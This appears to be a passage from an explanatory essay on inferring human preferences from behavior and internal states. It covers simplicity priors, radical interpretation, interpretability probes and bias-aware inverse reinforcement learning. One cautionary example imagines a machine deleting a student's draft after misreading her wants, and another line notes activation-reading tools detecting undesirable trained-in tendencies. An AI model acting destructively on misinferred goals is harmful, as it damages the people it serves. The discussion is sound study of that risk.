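The degenerate pairs might look simple only because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Contented Felix's planner checks the reward for every available food, and each time the reward function has to compute his policy. If a shop sold a thousand foods, his planner would run the whole policy a thousand times to choose one meal.

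Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that penalize long running times. One adds the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds only the logarithm of the running time. Making a program a thousand times slower adds about 10 bits to its complexity on the logarithmic measure, but could add billions on the other.

The creature of habit avoids both penalties because his planner doesn't use the rewards and so runs as fast as the policy. The contented and self-defeating pairs avoid them only if a planner can use the code of the program that computes the rewards, not just its outputs. The planner can then detect that the program is the policy in another form, and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that, with such a planner, Proposition 7 holds for these pairs too, on either measure. Reversing both halves of a pair also takes almost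 no time, so running time doesn't help to separate weak-willed Felix from embarrassed Felix.

Other proposals limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. This doesn't work, because each degenerate pair has one half that is as simple as possible. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But we could then describe Felix as a creature of habit at the shop and contented at night, and adjust the mixture until it met the requirement.

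### How much is a few bits worth?

Armstrong and Mindermann submitted an earlier draft to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The draft's version of Proposition 7 put the degenerate pairs among a certain number of the simplest pairs. One of the three reviewers pointed out that this number grows exponentially with the constant, which could be large because it has to cover several operations at once. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant, but the published paper doesn't give one.

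A pair within *c* bits of the simplest can still be much less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make this calculation, but under a simplicity prior, a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary computer code. If weak-willed Felix were the simplest pair and the creature of habit took 20 more bits, the observer could safely ignore the creature of habit.

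The outcome depends on which pair is shorter.

| Length of the weak-willed pair | Length of the creature of habit | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | A million to one for weak-willed |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Even |
| 1,300 bits | 1,020 bits | 2²⁸⁰ to one for the creature of habit |

Proposition 7 limits how much more complex a degenerate pair can be than the correct one, but there is no limit on how much simpler it can be. The simplicity prior badly misleads the observer if Conjecture 9 is true, but it may give her the right answer with great confidence if the conjecture is false.

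Reversal is a greater threat because it may not make the program any longer. Suppose the program for weak-willed Felix says that salad is worth 1 and cake −1, and that at the shop he takes the food with the maximum reward. The program for embarrassed Felix swaps the two values and replaces "max" with "min". The two programs have the same length, so the prior gives them equal probabilities and doesn't help Greta choose between them.

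In a more complicated program, the planner might use the rewards in a hundred places. The easiest way to reverse it would be to put one minus sign where the rewards enter the planner and another in front of the reward function. If a character takes 8 bits, the two minus signs add 16, which puts the odds at 65,536 to one in favor of the program without them. A detail of how we write programs could therefore turn a toss-up into near certainty. The program with the minus signs may still be the one that describes what he really wants.

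The same reviewer objected that the draft assumed without justification that reasonable pairs are complex even when the policy is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's response convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still thought the "no free lunch" theorem added little to the one Everitt and colleagues had already proved. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their result about simplicity more. Another reviewer praised the paper's quality and originality. The remaining reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without any experiments, and noted that existing methods often perform well even when they don't recover the true reward function. That is a fair point about machines that only need to copy a skill, but Greta isn't trying to copy Felix.

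### Does the same argument apply to physics?

One objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining its initial conditions with the laws of nature, which turn those conditions into everything that happens later. The laws resemble a planner, and the initial conditions resemble a reward function. We can make degenerate pairs here too. In one, the universe begins with nothing, and the only law is that this particular history occurs. In another, the initial conditions already contain the whole history, and the laws do nothing. We can build both from the true laws and conditions, so they are only a little more complex than the true pair. If the argument about Felix is sound, we can't find the laws of physics by preferring simpler explanations either, and most people think we can.

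The objection also casts doubt on the evidence for Conjecture 9. The laws of physics are complicated, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing, but neither fact suggests that the true laws are more complex than the degenerate ones. Similarly, a reasonable account of Felix could be very complex and still be the simplest account of his behavior, because his behavior is also complex. If the shortest program that produces it represents what he wants and pursues it imperfectly, that program already contains the weak-willed pair. The degenerate pairs would have to be built from that program, so they would be slightly longer.

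Defenders of the conjecture can answer that a reasonable pair must specify both what Felix does and which of his actions are mistakes. If the mistakes are even partly independent of the behavior, a program that specifies both must be longer than one that specifies only the behavior. That conditional is true, but the independence of the mistakes is in dispute. If the shortest program for his behavior already marks certain actions as mistakes, specifying them adds no length. Nobody has shown that it does, and no simple calculation on a policy produces a list of the mistakes in it. The burden of proof is hard to assign, because nobody has written down the shortest program for a human being's behavior.

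Physics differs from psychology in several ways that make simplicity more useful to physicists. Physicists who only want to predict what will happen don't need to divide history correctly between laws and initial conditions, because every pair predicts the same history. The division matters when they ask what would have happened if things had been different. For example, if the law were "this particular history occurs", doubling the Moon's mass would not change the tides, because that law ignores the initial conditions.

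They can also see the laws at work on many different inputs. The laws turn the state of the world at noon into its state a minute later, then turn that state into the next. A law that ignored the current state would fail as soon as two different states were followed by different results. Felix's planner only ever receives one input, his own reward function. A planner that ignores rewards can't fail in the same way unless someone changes what Felix wants without changing how he thinks.

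Finally, reversing the signs of electric charges is harmless. Benjamin Franklin's convention made electrons negative, and if he had chosen the opposite sign, all the forces would be the same. But reversing Felix's pair changes what Greta should serve him.

Simplicity can still help observers choose between ordinary explanations. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but rarely gives them money, does so only when others are watching, and never checks whether it does any good. We could say he wants to help but is forgetful, shy about giving in private, and bad at judging results. Or we could say he wants people to think he cares. Most people would prefer the second explanation, at least partly because it is simpler.

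But the simplest account of a person may not divide neatly into wants and a way of pursuing them. It might have dozens of interacting parts, such as habits, moods, fears and plans. We would then have to decide which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct, and we couldn't work that out from the length of the program.

### Scoring the agent by how well it serves a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including ones that ignore or defeat the person's wants. Some proposals avoid this by scoring possible goals by how well the agent would serve them, with a penalty for complex goals.

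Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses Bayesian inference to assign preferences to physical objects. He imagines a world made of cells whose states change by fixed rules, and treats each possible utility function as a hypothesis about the preferences of a particular arrangement of cells. The probability of a utility function given the arrangement is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an approximately rational agent with that utility function would have chosen the arrangement. For the prior, he suggests one that favors simpler utility functions.

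The second number prevents us from crediting things with goals that anything would serve. Oesterheld's example is entropy, a physical measure of disorder. It increases almost everywhere, but we don't say that a rock wants to increase it. Suppose there are 100 possible arrangements, of which 50 serve one goal well and only 2 serve another. An arrangement that serves both had a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen for the first goal and a 1 in 2 chance for the second, so the evidence favors the second goal by 25 to 1. If the second goal takes 3 more bits to describe, the prior favors the first by 8 to 1, and the overall odds are about 3 to 1 for the second.

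Oesterheld assumes that agents are approximately rational and says that the prior probabilities are ultimately subjective. In his view, only the physical arrangement exists, and we merely imagine that it has one true utility function, so the calculation doesn't uncover a hidden fact. He therefore measures the arrangement's welfare as an average over all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities.

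Oesterheld doesn't apply this approach to Felix, but doing so shows what the assumption of approximate rationality achieves. Suppose an approximately rational person has a 90 percent chance of choosing the food he wants at the shop, and separately a 90 percent chance of choosing it at night.

| What Felix wants | Chance of salad at the shop and cake at night |
|---|---|
| Salad at the shop, cake at night | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
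| Salad always | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Cake always | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Cake at the shop, salad at night | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The assumption counts heavily against self-defeating Felix. It favors the contented pair over "salad always" by 9 to 1. A simplicity prior would reverse this if the contented reward function took at least 4 more bits to describe, because 4 bits shift the odds by a factor of 16. But "salad always" and "cake always" are equally simple and explain Felix's behavior equally well, so Greta still can't tell whether his mistake happens at lunch or at night.

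AI researchers have proposed a related score for how strongly a policy seems to pursue a goal. An observer picks a possible goal and a possible set of beliefs, then finds the simplest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the policy does, given those beliefs. A program's complexity here includes both its length and its running time. From that complexity, she subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs. For example, if the simplest program has a complexity of 5,000 bits, and describing the goal takes 500 bits and the beliefs 300, the score is 4,200.

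This excludes contented Felix's reward function, since describing it means describing his policy. If the policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, so does the reward function, and the difference between them is zero. Running time has to count because otherwise no policy could score highly in a case like this. "Work out the best way to win at chess and do that" is hardly longer than the rules of chess, but a program that did so would take impossibly long to run. A program that plays as well in a few seconds needs a large store of knowledge about chess.

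The proposal assumes that the agent pursues its goal about as well as its computing resources allow. If a chess player loses because he can only think three moves ahead, we can still infer that he wants to win and help him look further. But the method fails for weak-willed Felix. A program that always takes salad is shorter than his policy and better at getting salad, so the method does not infer that he wants it. It is also only a conjecture that an agent with a high score has just one goal, and the first attempt to state that conjecture precisely seems to have failed.

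### Two ways to win the same bets

In all these approaches, the observer compares explanations that fit the behavior exactly, or at least tries to find the most probable one. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) considers what happens when interpreters accept some wrong predictions in return for a simpler account.

Dennett starts with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending someone a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, we can use fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in this sense. We can easily predict that a man will duck when we throw a brick at him if we assume that he sees it and doesn't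 want it to hit him. Predicting this by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals along his nerves would be hopeless.

Several real patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects it to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer mistakes. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones answers that his own saves a lot of work and that he is getting rich too. Dennett thinks there may be no basis for saying that one is right and the other wrong.

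Suppose Jones is wrong about 10 percent of the dots and Brown about 5 percent. Listing the exceptions takes about 422 bits for Jones and about 258 for Brown. If Brown's pattern takes 164 more bits to describe than Jones's, their total descriptions are equally long and a simplicity prior doesn't favor either. On even-money bets of $1, Jones makes an average of 80 cents a bet and Brown makes 90. If Jones can place nine bets in the time it takes Brown to place eight, they both average $7.20. Which method is better depends on how much time they have and how much a mistake costs them.

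According to the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett's account of belief also implies that if two interpretations made equally good sense of everything a person had done, no deeper fact would settle which was right. But he considers such a tie very improbable. Code breakers similarly find that long messages almost never have two sensible readings.

The trade-off between simplicity and noise still matters to someone who wants to help. Suppose Vera, the painter, goes to her studio nine days out of ten. Jones says she wants to paint, and accepts being wrong one day in ten. Brown notices that half of the days she misses come just after a bad review. He says she wants to paint except when a critic has upset her, and he is wrong only one day in twenty. Both predict her well enough to arrange her deliveries. But on the morning after a bad review, Jones would think she was making a mistake by staying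 in bed and would call her a taxi, while Brown would let her sleep. More observations might convince Jones that reviews affect her, but he couldn't learn from them whether reviews change what she wants or only stop her from doing it.

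## Would it help to see inside the agent?

Jones and Brown can't tell from Vera's behavior whether a bad review changes what she wants or only stops her from painting. They might hope to find out by looking inside her head. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems limit what an observer can infer from a policy, but two agents with the same policy can arrive at their actions through quite different internal processes.

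### Everything about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. She knows nothing yet about his mind or his language, and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

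Lewis imagined an all-knowing interpreter in order to ask how far the physical facts settle the mental ones. He assumed that two people physically alike in every respect couldn't differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. So if the physical facts fit two interpretations of Karl equally well, nothing settles which is correct. Quine had reasoned similarly, but he counted only facts about behavior.

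Davidson's interpreter starts with much less, since she knows only which sentences Karl accepts and in what circumstances. Lewis treated her task as one part of his problem, because his interpreter also has to discover which sentences Karl accepts, starting from the movements of Karl's mouth.

The physical facts are no use to her without principles that connect them to beliefs and desires. Lewis took his principles from common sense about people, and listed six:

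- Karl believes roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence, and wants roughly what we would want in his place.
- His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.
- He tries to speak truthfully in his own language, and expects others to do the same.
- A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- Unless he has some reason for secrecy, he is disposed to say what he believes.
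- His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis expected people to fit these principles only approximately, and thought he might have left some out.

None of the six principles mentions Karl's brain. They refer to his movements, what he could be brought to say, and the evidence and training life has given him, so an interpreter who relied on them would get little use out of knowing about his neurons. Applied to Felix, the second principle would favor the contented reading, on which he has a good reason to eat cake at night. The first would favor the weak-willed reading if the interpreter thinks people in his place ought to want to be healthy.

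Chalmers describes a version of the task that people can attempt, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter starts from the algorithm a system runs, the states it is in, and relevant facts about its surroundings. For an artificial neural network, she would know the strengths of the connections between its units (the weights), how active each unit is at a given moment (the activations), and the network's history. Engineers can record nearly all of this for an AI system, but nobody can for Karl.

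Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log" for AI systems. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. But even a partial log has to distinguish beliefs from goals. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is a war, although both represent a war.

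### Alice's poker hand

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how an agent's algorithm could reveal something that its action does not. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a 7, two 10s, a queen and a king, so she has three kings and two 10s. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two 10s. If his cards were random, the chance would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money already bet, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

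Alice may want money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The 0.1 below only illustrates how a confident opponent might make her feel.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| What the program looks at | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behavior |
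| Its estimate of her chance of winning | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Its rule | Call if the estimate is above 0.5 | Call if the estimate is below 0.5 |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

The two Alices want opposite things but act the same way because their beliefs differ too. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was at the table.

Watching more hands would also distinguish these two programs. If Alice held poor cards and Bob looked confident, the first program would fold and the second would call. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could learn what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she already knew Bob's cards. They add that we rely on many normative assumptions when we do this.

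Reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest. The estimate in the first program is named "P_win", but a programmer could have named it anything, and nothing in a brain is labeled. If we rename the estimate *x*, the program calculates *x* from the cards and calls if *x* is above 0.5. We can describe the Alice who runs this program in at least three ways.

| What *x* stands for | What she wants | What she gets wrong |
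|---|---|---|
| Her chance of winning | Money | Nothing |
| Her chance of losing | To let Bob win | She thinks strong hands are weak |
| Her chance of winning | To let Bob win | She does the opposite of what would get her what she wants |

These descriptions fit the same program line by line, so they imply the same play in every hand she could be dealt. Even when we know her algorithm, we still have to decide what she believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with symbol grounding, an old problem in artificial intelligence about how the symbols inside a system come to mean anything outside it.

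### A complete model of the brain

Armstrong wrote *Learning human preferences* (2020) because he had trouble getting people to see what his paper with Mindermann implied. In a comment on it, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't, unless we also had a function from a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

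Armstrong's answer was much the same. He distinguished three things we might know about an agent: what it does in every situation, the algorithm by which it does it, and which parts of that algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and its way of choosing. Favoring simpler explanations is a good way to infer the algorithm from the behavior, but a poor way to decide which parts are which. If two parts of the algorithm both receive information from the senses and both affect the choice of action, we could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and the description would be just as sensible. We could also reduce the beliefs and preferences to parts that only pass signals along and count everything else as the "way of choosing", which gives us the creature of habit again.

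A brain model could still be very useful, depending on how the brain is organized. In the more optimistic of two possibilities Armstrong describes, the brain keeps wants, beliefs and errors fairly separate. A learning algorithm would then need only a few labeled examples, such as a case of anchoring bias marked as a bias, to find the boundaries between them. After that, it would know what "want" and "mistake" mean in psychology books and novels, so it could learn more from them instead of treating them only as more human behavior to predict.

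On the pessimistic possibility, wants and errors share much of the same machinery. Armstrong's example is the moral feeling that some acts are impure, which reuses part of the emotion of disgust. He also thinks the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. When a man offers more for chocolate after seeing a large number, we could say that the number distorted his judgment, or that he likes chocolate better after seeing large numbers. An algorithm that learned from a few labeled examples might form a category that matched our idea of a preference in those cases but mixed preferences with other things elsewhere. Armstrong says that making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't help, just as even the most intelligent machine would fail to classify pictures if we gave it the wrong labels.

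People read one another's wants easily, so we might look for the part of the brain that does this and copy its judgments. Armstrong replies that this part may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, in which case we would have to understand how people read minds before we could find it.

Nobody knows which possibility is closer to the truth. The poker programs don't help us guess, because Armstrong and Mindermann wrote them with one line for the belief and another for the choice, and evolved minds may not separate the two so clearly.

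### Information and use

Philosophers have many theories of what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two principles in most of them. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it does. If a state makes an animal stalk, chase and pounce on mice, it probably represents mice.

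The information principle rules out one of the three descriptions of Alice. *x* is high when she is likely to win and low when she is likely to lose, so it can't stand for her chance of losing. In the other two descriptions, *x* is her chance of winning. They differ in whether she wants to win, and we can't learn that from a correlation between *x* and the cards.

In the classic form of the use principle, a system desires something roughly when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Alice calls when she believes she will win, so the principle implies that she wants to win. But it assumes that people's actions serve their desires, so it can't detect a desire that someone always fails to act on. Applied to Felix, it gives the contented reading.

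Both principles have trouble in simpler cases too. According to Chalmers, information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy, while use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open. It is also unclear which conditions are the right ones. If a neuron fires when a cat walks past and also when a fox does so at dusk, it might represent "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "cat, or fox at dusk" and never be wrong. On history-based theories, which philosophers call teleological, the neuron represents whatever it correlated with while the animal's ancestors were evolving or while the animal was learning.

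Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggested looking at other members of the same kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When its hardware is in a certain state, it has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If one 58C had a fault that gave the state different effects, we would still say that the number was in register 17, although we would have no reason to say so from the faulty calculator alone. Lewis thought we should interpret people in the same way. The correct interpretation of Karl is the one given by the scheme that works best for people in general.

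This suggests a way to tell Ruth from Paul. Suppose a certain brain state makes most people who have it run out into the rain, and Paul has it. But one connection in his brain works backwards, so the state sends him indoors. On Lewis's view, Paul wants to get wet, and a scan could reveal this even though nothing he does or says ever will. Others would say that there is nothing to reveal. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), describe a view called interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behavior well, whether or not any particular inner state corresponds to them.

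Even on Lewis's view, the comparison works only for unusual people. Paul's fault shows up because other brains lack it. If nearly everyone eats the way Felix does, the scheme on which they are all weak-willed and the scheme on which they are all embarrassed may do equally well. Lewis says that when the best schemes tie, a person's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. He says we could attribute to such a person only the attitudes that all the schemes agree on, which would leave Felix with no view about food. Or we could attribute every attitude that any scheme assigns, so that Felix prefers salad to cake and cake to salad. Lewis also admits that it may be unclear which kind a person belongs to. If human brains differ enough, Karl might be the only member of his kind.

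### Finding a board inside a network

Researchers have applied both principles to artificial neural networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses as a case study an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in which they trained a language model on records of the board game Othello. The records were lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, and the model never saw a board or the rules. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them all.

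Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board. They trained probes, which are small separate programs that use only the network's activations to predict whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, or about one per board.

This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations. If the probe read a certain square as black, they changed the activations so that it read white, and the network then predicted moves that would be legal with a white disc there. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Lin and colleagues (2024) later found that the network also relies on many separate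 rules of thumb.

The network therefore has something like a belief about each square. The experiment doesn't show what the network is trying to do. It might be trying to follow the rules or to continue a list of moves in the usual way, or it might have no goal at all. Its representation of the board would be equally useful in each case. Chalmers points out that training a probe requires knowing the right answers in advance. Li and colleagues could check whether there was a black disc on a square, but there is nothing comparable to check for a goal. He concludes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

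Finding an agent's beliefs could still tell us something about its desires. Goldstein and Levinstein also report a study in which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. If researchers could read people's credences in this way, they could tell Ruth from Tom without waiting for a downpour, but they would still have to assume that both choose sensibly.

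Two newer methods come closer to revealing goals. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku turns an input into an output. When it wrote poetry, representations of possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that led up to them. This looks like planning, but since a language model learns mainly by predicting text, the rhyme could also be a prediction of how the line will end. Because the model writes the line itself, expecting an ending and aiming for it can have the same effect on the words in between. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models have detected undesirable tendencies that further training had introduced into a network. Their answers may include words like "goal", but whether they use such words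 correctly depends on what they have learned to call a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are less sure that the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. The models' behavior in games suggests they might, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

Changing an inner state can reveal more than observing it. Suppose an experimenter could alter single states in Ruth's brain. If altering one state makes her leave her umbrella at home and water the garden, that state was probably her belief that it would rain. If altering another makes her leave her umbrella at home and take up swimming, that state was probably her dislike of getting wet. A belief and a desire that lead to the same action usually affect different other actions, so such an experiment could tell them apart.

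Separating a desire from an error is harder. Suppose the experimenter finds a state in Felix's brain that is active only at night, and when she suppresses it, he eats salad instead of cake. The state may be an impulse that overrides his wish for salad, or a wish for cake that he has only at night. She can trace every connection it has to the rest of his brain, but she still has to decide which kinds of connection make something a wish.

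## Which extra assumptions make preferences recoverable in practice?

Researchers who infer preferences from behavior usually assume something about how the agent plans, or assume they already know some of its rewards, and then infer the rest. An observer who allows for only a few kinds of mistake can learn a lot from each choice, but she will misread any other kind of mistake as a preference.

### Perfect and noisy rationality

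The strictest assumption is that the agent always takes the best option. If Felix eats cake one night, an observer who assumes this concludes that he likes cake at least as much as salad. If he absent-mindedly takes salad the next night, the observer has to conclude that he likes the two equally.

Most researchers leave room for slips by assuming noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, as with the man who usually ordered tea but sometimes coffee or cocoa. In full, the probability that such an agent takes option *a* is

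*P*(*a*) = exp(β*v*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*v*(*b*))

exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*, *v*(*a*) is the expected value of option *a*, and the sum runs over all the options. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and it makes fewer mistakes as β increases.

Suppose salad is worth 1 to Felix, cake is worth −1, and β is 1. The formula implies that he will take salad on 88 percent of nights and cake on 12 percent, so the probability of ten cakes in a row is about 1 in 1.7 billion. If the two values were reversed, it would be 28 percent. The observer therefore becomes almost certain that he wants cake at night. If she also assumes that his taste in food is the same all day, his ten salads at lunch cancel out the ten cakes, and she concludes that he is indifferent, even though he chose salad at every lunch and cake every night.

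Noisy rationality allows for slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse, but it can't be used to detect a mistake that someone makes every time. It also rules out Paul, because β can't be negative. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between data from real people and data generated by the standard formulas.

### A list of known biases

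An observer can also build particular mistakes into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their agents are noisily rational, but they may be wrong about the world, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, so that an outcome *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. Such an agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. A sophisticated agent foresees this reversal and plans around it, while a naive one doesn't foresee it.

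Evans and colleagues placed their agents in a small grid town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two donut stores. Alice sets out on the shortest path to the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way. The other donut store was closer to her starting point, so her route makes no sense whichever food she wanted. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut stores.

Suppose *k* is 1 and Alice values donuts at 6 and the cafe at 12. The nearer donut store is 3 steps from her starting point, and the cafe is 6 steps away, on a path that passes the other donut store after 4 steps. When she sets out, the discounted value of the cafe is 12/7, or about 1.7, and that of the nearer donuts is 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the second donut store, the donuts are worth 6 and the discounted value of the cafe is 12/3, or 4, so she goes in. If she valued the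 cafe at less than 10.5, she would have gone straight to the nearer donuts, and if she valued it at more than 18, she would have walked past the second store. An observer can therefore infer from her detour that she values the cafe more than the donuts, and roughly how much more, although she never got there.

In another test, an agent went to the donut store on two trips and took Beth's route to the cafe on a third. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the third trip as noise.

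If temptation is on the observer's list of biases and embarrassment isn't, she will conclude that Felix is weak-willed and wants salad. If embarrassment is on the list and temptation isn't, she will conclude that he wants cake. If both are on the list, she can't tell which he wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes how the wrong list can mislead an observer. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she has underestimated the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer whose only explanation is a weakness for immediate rewards might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

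An agent's bias can help an observer infer its preferences if she knows what the bias is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of an agent choosing a path near a hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its path doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues also confirmed in experiments that assuming the wrong bias can lead to large errors, which shrink as the assumed bias gets closer to the real one.

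### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all of people's biases, so they tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the agent wanted in some of the situations or that the agent is close to rational.

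Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of agent, one was perfectly rational, five had biases such as overconfidence or a weakness for nearby rewards, and six were noisy versions of these. The planner was a neural network. In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 grids how an agent planned, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the version that assumed near-rationality, they first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's actual behavior. For comparison, they also used the same network to infer rewards while assuming throughout that the agent was perfectly or noisily rational.

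They scored each method by giving the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

| Agent | Assumed perfectly rational | Assumed noisily rational | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned starting near rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Noisily rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
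| Noisy, and naive about temptation | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

On average, both learned planners did better than the fixed assumptions. But a neural network is only an approximate planner, and the approximation substantially reduced performance. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, they recovered 98 percent of the reward for the perfectly rational agent. The exact algorithm also beat the planner learned from known rewards for every biased agent without noise. It did badly with some noisy agents, recovering 9 percent for the noisily rational one. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from using a network, and that for the foreseeable future researchers would need some knowledge of human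 biases as well as data.

The network's starting point also matters. Without the initial training on a rational agent, it predicted the perfectly rational agent's moves in new grids better than any other method, getting 72 percent right, compared with 64 percent after the initial training. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum reward. It had found a planner-reward pair that fitted the behavior well but was useless for helping the agent.

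Neither assumption would settle Felix's case easily. Starting from a rational planner doesn't tell Greta whether Felix is weak-willed or embarrassed, since both explanations differ from rational planning by one mistake a day. Known rewards would help, but someone would first have to say what Felix really wanted at many other meals. Shah and colleagues also didn't test their method on real people, whose biases may vary between kinds of task.

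### Decisions under uncertainty

An observer can learn more from hard decisions than from easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An unnecessary treatment has a loss of *c*, and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − *c*. If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *c* for treating and *q* × (1 − *c*) for not treating, so treating is better when *q* is greater than *c*. A doctor whose threshold for treating is 10 percent therefore thinks that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

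If every patient were either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, all good doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could infer *c* from them. Laidlaw and Russell proved this and worked out how many decisions an observer needs to see when cases are uncertain. If the patients' probabilities of having a heart attack are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients have probabilities close to the doctor's threshold, the observer needs about 740.

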